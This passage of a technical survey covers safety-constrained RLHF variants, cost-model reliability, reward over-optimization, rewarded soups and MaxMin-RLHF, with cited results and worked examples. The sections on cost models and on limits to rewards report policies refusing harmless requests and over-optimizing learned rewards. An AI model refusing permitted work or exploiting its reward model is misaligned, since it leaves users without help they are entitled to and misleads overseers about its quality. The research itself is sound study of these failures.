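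Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The costs of −3, −3 and +5 become 0, 0 and 5, which average 1.67, so the safe responses no longer offset the harmful one. RePO trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe and subtracts a weighted cost when it is not. The weight can only rise, up to a cap.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
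|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B has an average cost of −12.50, far below any limit that Dai and colleagues set, yet more than 9% of its responses have a positive cost. RePO reduces that share on both models and also has higher average helpfulness scores. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train RePO and to evaluate the results, which favors RePO because it directly targets positive costs. GPT-4 ranks the methods in the same order, but its safety rates are not comparable with the cost model's because most of its prompts were different.

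*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the policy's costs with the starting model's. The method sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and rewards the policy wherever its cost is lower. The paper reports better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, and competitive helpfulness. But the constraint counts only the improvements. If the starting model's costs are −1, −1 and +5 and the new policy's are −10, −10 and +8, the improvements average 6 even though the worst response has become worse. Developers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the highest costs.

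### Repairs that keep the average

A policy may meet the limit on average cost for its training prompts only by luck. To address this risk, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the limit stricter during training by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the finished policy on held-out prompts and reject it unless a statistical upper bound on its average cost is below the limit.

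The method was allowed a failure rate of 10% and had no failures in 30 trials. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would do this well about 4% of the time, so the result is decent evidence that the guarantee holds. GPT-4 also compared a Llama 3.2-3B model trained with this method to a Safe RLHF version. On helpfulness, it preferred the new model in 55% of comparisons and the Safe RLHF version in 30%. On harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

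However, the guarantee covers only the average cost, and it holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also left the safety-label terms out of their cost model's loss. Without those terms, a cost of zero need not separate safe responses from unsafe ones, so it is unclear how safe a policy with an average cost below zero is.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which they subtract whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps any violation as small as the developer likes, though they chose a moderate one by experiment. Their method averages the costs before ignoring negative values, whereas RePO ignores negative values before averaging. Costs of −3, −3 and +5 therefore get no penalty under their method, because the average is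 negative.

On 1,172 prompts, people preferred Pandit and colleagues' model for helpfulness 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. For harmlessness, the counts were 677 and 455, and the rest were ties. Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so the fixed penalty may not have caused the improvement.

Safe RLHF can also be unstable to train. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes training for safety and helpfulness in separate steps, describes Safe RLHF as "more complex and unstable" than standard RLHF because the policy and the multiplier change together. The multiplier can keep rising until the policy is too cautious, then fall until the policy is too harmful. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the usual theory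 guarantees convergence only for an average over training steps, while developers deploy the final policy.

Their update estimates the next violation as twice the current one minus the previous one. If the average cost falls from 5 above the limit to 3 above it, the multiplier changes as if the violation were 1, so it slows down before it overshoots. They proved that the final policy converges to the optimum in the idealized setting, and to a point near it for a neural network. The new update beat the standard one in their experiment, but they deliberately chose step sizes that make the standard one unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, so the original training runs may not have had this instability.

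Chittepu and colleagues also use their fixed-λ result to apply the limit without retraining the policy. They estimate the right λ from the unchanged model's responses to a small set of prompts. For each new prompt, the model writes several responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest R − λC. On Llama 3.2-3B, the estimate was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of the methods they tested.

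### Trusting the cost model

All of these methods rely on a learned cost model. If the model wrongly gives a harmful response a cost of −3, the response passes RePO's cutoff and lowers the average cost that the other methods check. Scoring harmless responses as harmful makes a policy refuse harmless requests.

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model often makes the second error because it reacts to words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" received a positive cost. In their human review of Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts, reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model accepted only 86 of those.

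That is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, or with the 90.58% of Safe RLHF responses that passed the cost model in Peng and colleagues' test. Pandit and colleagues' prompts include jailbreaks and innocent questions that contain alarming words, which probably explains part of the gap. None of these figures is a general error rate.

Pandit and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that comparisons between responses outnumber the safety labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. But Dai and colleagues' published loss includes two safety-label terms for every comparison, so comparisons do not outnumber labels. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained only on safety labels from 2,500 examples, also made errors. Reviewers judged that 72 of the 786 Safe RLHF responses it accepted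 were unsafe.

### Limits on the rewards themselves

Safe RLHF limits harm but sets no ceiling on the helpfulness reward, so a policy can still over-optimize it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to address over-optimization in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They studied rewards built from several simpler reward models, each reliable only up to some score. Correlations between the component rewards significantly affected these thresholds, so a maximum that is safe for one reward alone may be wrong when the policy trains on several.

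Their method uses Lagrange multipliers as changing weights that keep each reward within its useful range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements it in two steps. The first step was to train policies on a reward model with no KL penalty and compare the scores with those of a trusted "gold" model to find where the reward stopped being useful. The second was to train a policy to reach that point and stay there. The multipliers range from −1 to 1, and a negative one makes the reward count against a response, which can bring an excessive score back down.

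Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for these points during a single training run. Finding them still requires a measure of quality more reliable than the rewards, but the developer needs it only for occasional checks, not as the training target.

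## Rewarded soups: one policy per reward, combined after training

Llama 2-Chat and Safe RLHF each end with a single policy, so every user gets the same balance between helpfulness and safety. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead train a separate policy on each reward and combine the policies after training, once somebody knows which balance they want.

### Why wait until after training

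Rame and colleagues combine the policies after training mainly because the right trade-off differs between users and isn't known when training starts. One reader wants a summary that covers everything, another wants one without mistakes, and either may later change their mind. An engineer who fixes the reward weights in advance has to guess both what users want and how the trained policy will behave, which is hard to predict because a small change in the weights can change the policy a lot. They also object that fixing the weights early leaves a value judgment to engineers and a small pool of crowdworkers, mostly in the United States.

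They therefore aim for a set of policies called the Pareto front. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Suppose three policies score (5, 2), (4, 4) and (3, 3) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is not on the front, because the second beats it on both. If these are the only policies available, the first two are on the front, and choosing between them requires deciding how much each criterion matters.

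### The recipe and its cost

The method has three steps:

1. Start from one model that already follows instructions, and fine-tune a separate copy of it on each reward. Each copy becomes an expert in its own reward.
2. Average the experts' parameters, the numbers that make up each network. With two experts, the mixed policy is θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, where the coefficients a₁ and a₂ are at least zero and add up to 1.
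3. Choose the coefficients. If the user's weights on the rewards are known, use those. Otherwise, try several mixes on sample prompts and keep the one that does best by the user's own standard.

If a parameter is 0.2 in one expert and 0.6 in the other, an equal mix sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more compute than running one expert.

The standard alternative trains a new policy on each weighted sum of the rewards. With weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs for two rewards and 286 for four, while a soup takes two and four. However, *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) points out that a soup requires the developer to store one model per reward and recompute the average for every new set of weights. Low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that leave the original model unchanged, reduce the storage,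 and Rame and colleagues used them for their language models.

### Two hypotheses and a lemma

It is surprising that averaging works, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging networks trained from scratch generally fails, but fine-tuning from a shared starting model keeps the experts close together. When networks are close enough, averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses, which they tested by experiment and proved only approximately, in a simplified setting.

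The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward R, the mix should score at least as well as the same mix of the experts' scores:

R(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂) ≥ a₁R(θ₁) + a₂R(θ₂)

If the experts score 0 and 10 for helpfulness, an equal mix has to reach at least 5.

The second hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is much stronger. Under it, the mixes cover the whole Pareto front, so for every policy on the front, some mix earns the same rewards. The front here is limited to policies that the same fine-tuning procedure could reach, since better data or a better algorithm could always move it.

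By Lemma 1, if the second hypothesis holds and a user's true reward is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training, some mix is optimal for that user. The best policy for the user must be on the front, because a policy that beat it on every reward would also have a higher weighted sum, and by the second hypothesis some mix matches that best policy.

The lemma does not cover users who will accept only a certain amount of harm, as in Safe RLHF, because no fixed set of weights expresses such a limit. It also does not cover users who care about a quality that none of the rewards measure. Soups may still help these users, though the lemma doesn't guarantee it. In an image-captioning experiment, mixes beat both experts on several metrics that were not weighted sums of the two training rewards.

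### Results with LLaMA-7B

For their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with PPO to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. These goals conflict when space is short. For a news story about vigilantes in Malawi, the policy trained for completeness produced a summary that included the suspected vampires whom mobs had killed and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The policy trained for faithfulness produced only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." Mixes of the two policies gradually dropped the details as the faithfulness policy's share increased.

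In both tasks, the mixes scored above the straight line between the experts, as linear mode connectivity requires. Rame and colleagues compared the soups with policies trained on different weighted sums of the rewards to test Pareto optimality. They measured each front by its hypervolume, which they defined as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewarded soups | One policy per weighting |
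|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup is about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit, which is impressive for two training runs. But the comparison shows only that soups roughly match the method that needs more training. The true Pareto front is unknown, and both methods could fall short of it.

The experiments on a conversational assistant provide less evidence about alignment than their name suggests. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but all four reward models scored answers for adequacy. The models differed in architecture and training, so the experiments tested whether a soup can reconcile different measures of the same attribute, not whether it can balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

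Rame and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that soups do best when the rewards are similar. In captioning, training on weighted sums of the rewards beat the soup when one reward, the metric METEOR, conflicted with the others. Soups also did worse in image generation after the team added a reward inversely correlated with image quality. They expect less favorable results when rewards are fully opposed.

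### How averaging can miss the best compromise

A toy model with two parameters, x and y, shows how the second hypothesis can fail while the first holds. Let the rewards be

R1 = −(x² + 4y²)

R2 = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The expert for R1 is at (0, 0), where R1 is 0 and R2 is −5. The expert for R2 is at (1, 1), where R1 is −5 and R2 is 0. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards. Linear mode connectivity requires a score of at least −2.5 there, the average of 0 and −5, so the midpoint meets the condition, as does every other mix of the two experts.

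But the point (0.8, 0.2) scores −0.80 on both R1 and R2, which no mix of the experts can match. Every mix has x equal to y. That shared value must be 0.4 or less to score at least −0.80 on R1, but 0.6 or more to score at least −0.80 on R2.

Averaging fails here because R1 depends mostly on y and R2 mostly on x. A good compromise takes y mainly from the first expert and x mainly from the second, but a soup applies the same coefficients to every parameter. Rame and colleagues derived a bound on the resulting loss for quadratic rewards like these. The bound depends on the ratio of the two rewards' sensitivities to each parameter, which is at most 4 in this example. With equal weights, the bound is 0.45, exactly the gap between −0.80 and −1.25. If the ratio were 1, the soup would lose nothing. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient, but estimating these for a network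 with billions of parameters is difficult.

### Tests on conflicting objectives

Later papers tested soups on helpfulness and harmlessness directly, usually as a baseline for a new method. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so these papers may overstate how much worse soups perform.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's data and scores the policies with the two reward models and with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge.

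| Policy | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward policy with the higher helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.23 | 7.13 |
| Single-reward policy with the higher harmlessness | −0.35 | 1.12 | 6.13 |
| Equal soup | −0.68 | −0.09 | 6.18 |
| Their method | 1.93 | 0.18 | 7.49 |

Linear mode connectivity requires the soup to score at least 0.78 for helpfulness, the midpoint of the single-reward policies' scores. It scored −0.68, lower than either policy. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. So even the weaker hypothesis can fail when the objectives conflict. Tan and colleagues instead trained one policy on both rewards, reducing the penalty for a loss on one reward when the other gained enough.

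He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, found a milder problem. They measured hypervolume as the area a set of policies covers, so higher is better here.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | One policy per weighting | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.905 | 9.047 | 10.220 |
| Humor and helpfulness | 6.100 | 6.769 | 14.176 |

The soups covered about 2% and 10% less area than the separately trained policies. This comparison favors the soups, because He and colleagues evaluated 11 soups but trained only five separate policies, and extra points can only add to the area. Changing the coefficients moved the soups in the right direction, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between the balance the user requested and the actual balance, but the soups offered a narrower and slightly worse range of policies than separate training did.

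Some of the loss comes from how the experts are trained rather than from the conflict itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, trained LLaMA2-7B experts with direct preference optimization. Merging hurt more on Anthropic's data than on their other dataset, where the two values conflict less. On Anthropic's data, a plain merge scored −0.14 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. Penalizing the second expert during training for parameter changes that were statistically dependent on the first's raised the scores to 1.56 and 0.52. Letting the merging coefficients add up to more than 1, so that each expert's changes need not shrink in the mix, raised them to 1.66 and 0.61.

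Another fix is to merge more often. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, average the experts at regular intervals and restart each from the average. Merging after every step amounts to training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and merging once at the end gives a rewarded soup. On Reddit summaries, merging every 40 of 160 steps scored 0.485, compared with 0.473 for the soup and 0.453 for the weighted sum. These rewards all measured summary quality, so the soup's lead over the weighted sum fits the pattern that soups do well when rewards are similar. On DNA sequence generation, the soup and the weighted sum tied.

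*Bone Soups* (2025) merges policies that were each trained on a mixture of rewards, and reports clearly better results than rewarded soups on Reddit summaries. Rame and colleagues had seen a hint of this in captioning, where adding to the soup a policy trained on the average reward improved the Pareto front.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A developer can also train a single policy to respond to the user's weights, as He and colleagues do. They put the weights at the start of the prompt and vary them during training. They reward the policy according to those weights, with a penalty if its average rewards stray too far from the requested balance. One training run covered 11 weightings, and the policy also handled weightings it had not seen in training. The right-hand column of their results above comes from this method.

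*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduced *LambdaMix*, which applies the reward weights to the parameters instead of the prompt. It keeps one adapter per reward and mixes them as a soup would, but trains them together. For each prompt, the current weights determine both the mix of adapters that generates the responses and how much each reward counts in the update. Every adapter therefore learns from the mixed policy's responses, whereas a soup's experts are combined only after training.

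On helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every merging method it was compared with, including plain rewarded soups, on all four base models. With Qwen3.5-9B it reached 0.874, compared with 0.776 for a policy given the reward weights in its prompt. Moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed LambdaMix's helpfulness score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for the prompted policy. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the best policy trained specifically for that balance scored 5.04 and 7.75.

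Karouzos and Aletras measured these scores with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, so an error in those models could inflate the score of any policy that learned to exploit it. Joint training also makes it less convenient to add a reward, because the policy then needs further training on all the rewards together, while a soup needs only one more expert.

### When the disagreement is between people

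So far, the separate rewards have mostly stood for separate criteria. They can also stand for groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what a group could have had. The minimum shortfall is proportional to

ε × (1 − the group's share of the data)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so if they supply 90% and 10% of the comparisons, the minimum shortfall is nine times as large for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out serving distinct groups perfectly with one pooled reward, though the shortfall may be small if their preferences are close.

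An experiment with movie reviews illustrated this. Most of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the rest preferred short reviews and hardly cared about tone. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, although short, positive reviews would have pleased both groups.

Their alternative first learns a reward model for each group. The data don't need group labels, but they must identify which comparisons came from the same person. An algorithm called expectation-maximization alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the annotators assigned to it.

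Training then maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. Suppose policy A gives the majority an average reward of 10 and the minority 2, while policy B gives them 5 and 4. With the groups weighted 90 to 10, A has the higher weighted average, 9.2 to 4.9. The max-min rule ranks B higher because its worst-off group gets 4 instead of 2.

The max-min rule protects small groups, but it can make a large group much worse off for a slight gain elsewhere. It also depends on comparing reward levels between groups, although Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. If we add 10 to all of the minority's rewards, the majority becomes the worst-off group under both policies, so the rule picks A. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, since adding a constant raises both policies' totals equally. Anyone using the max-min rule therefore has to decide what counts as an equal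 level of satisfaction, which the preference comparisons don't determine.

Rewarded soups and MaxMin-RLHF differ in who sets the weights. In a rewarded soup, each user sets them, so people who disagree can have different policies. With MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses a fairness rule, and everyone shares the resulting policy. A shared policy cannot give every group its favorite, just as one reward function cannot represent the preferences of a diverse society.

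Personal policies work well for disagreements about length or tone, where the user bears the consequences, but badly for harmlessness, since a user who wants help with a crime would set its weight to zero. Rame and colleagues also worry that personalization could reinforce people's biases and worsen polarization. They favor letting users choose their own balance only within limits, perhaps set by expert models trained on carefully inspected rewards.
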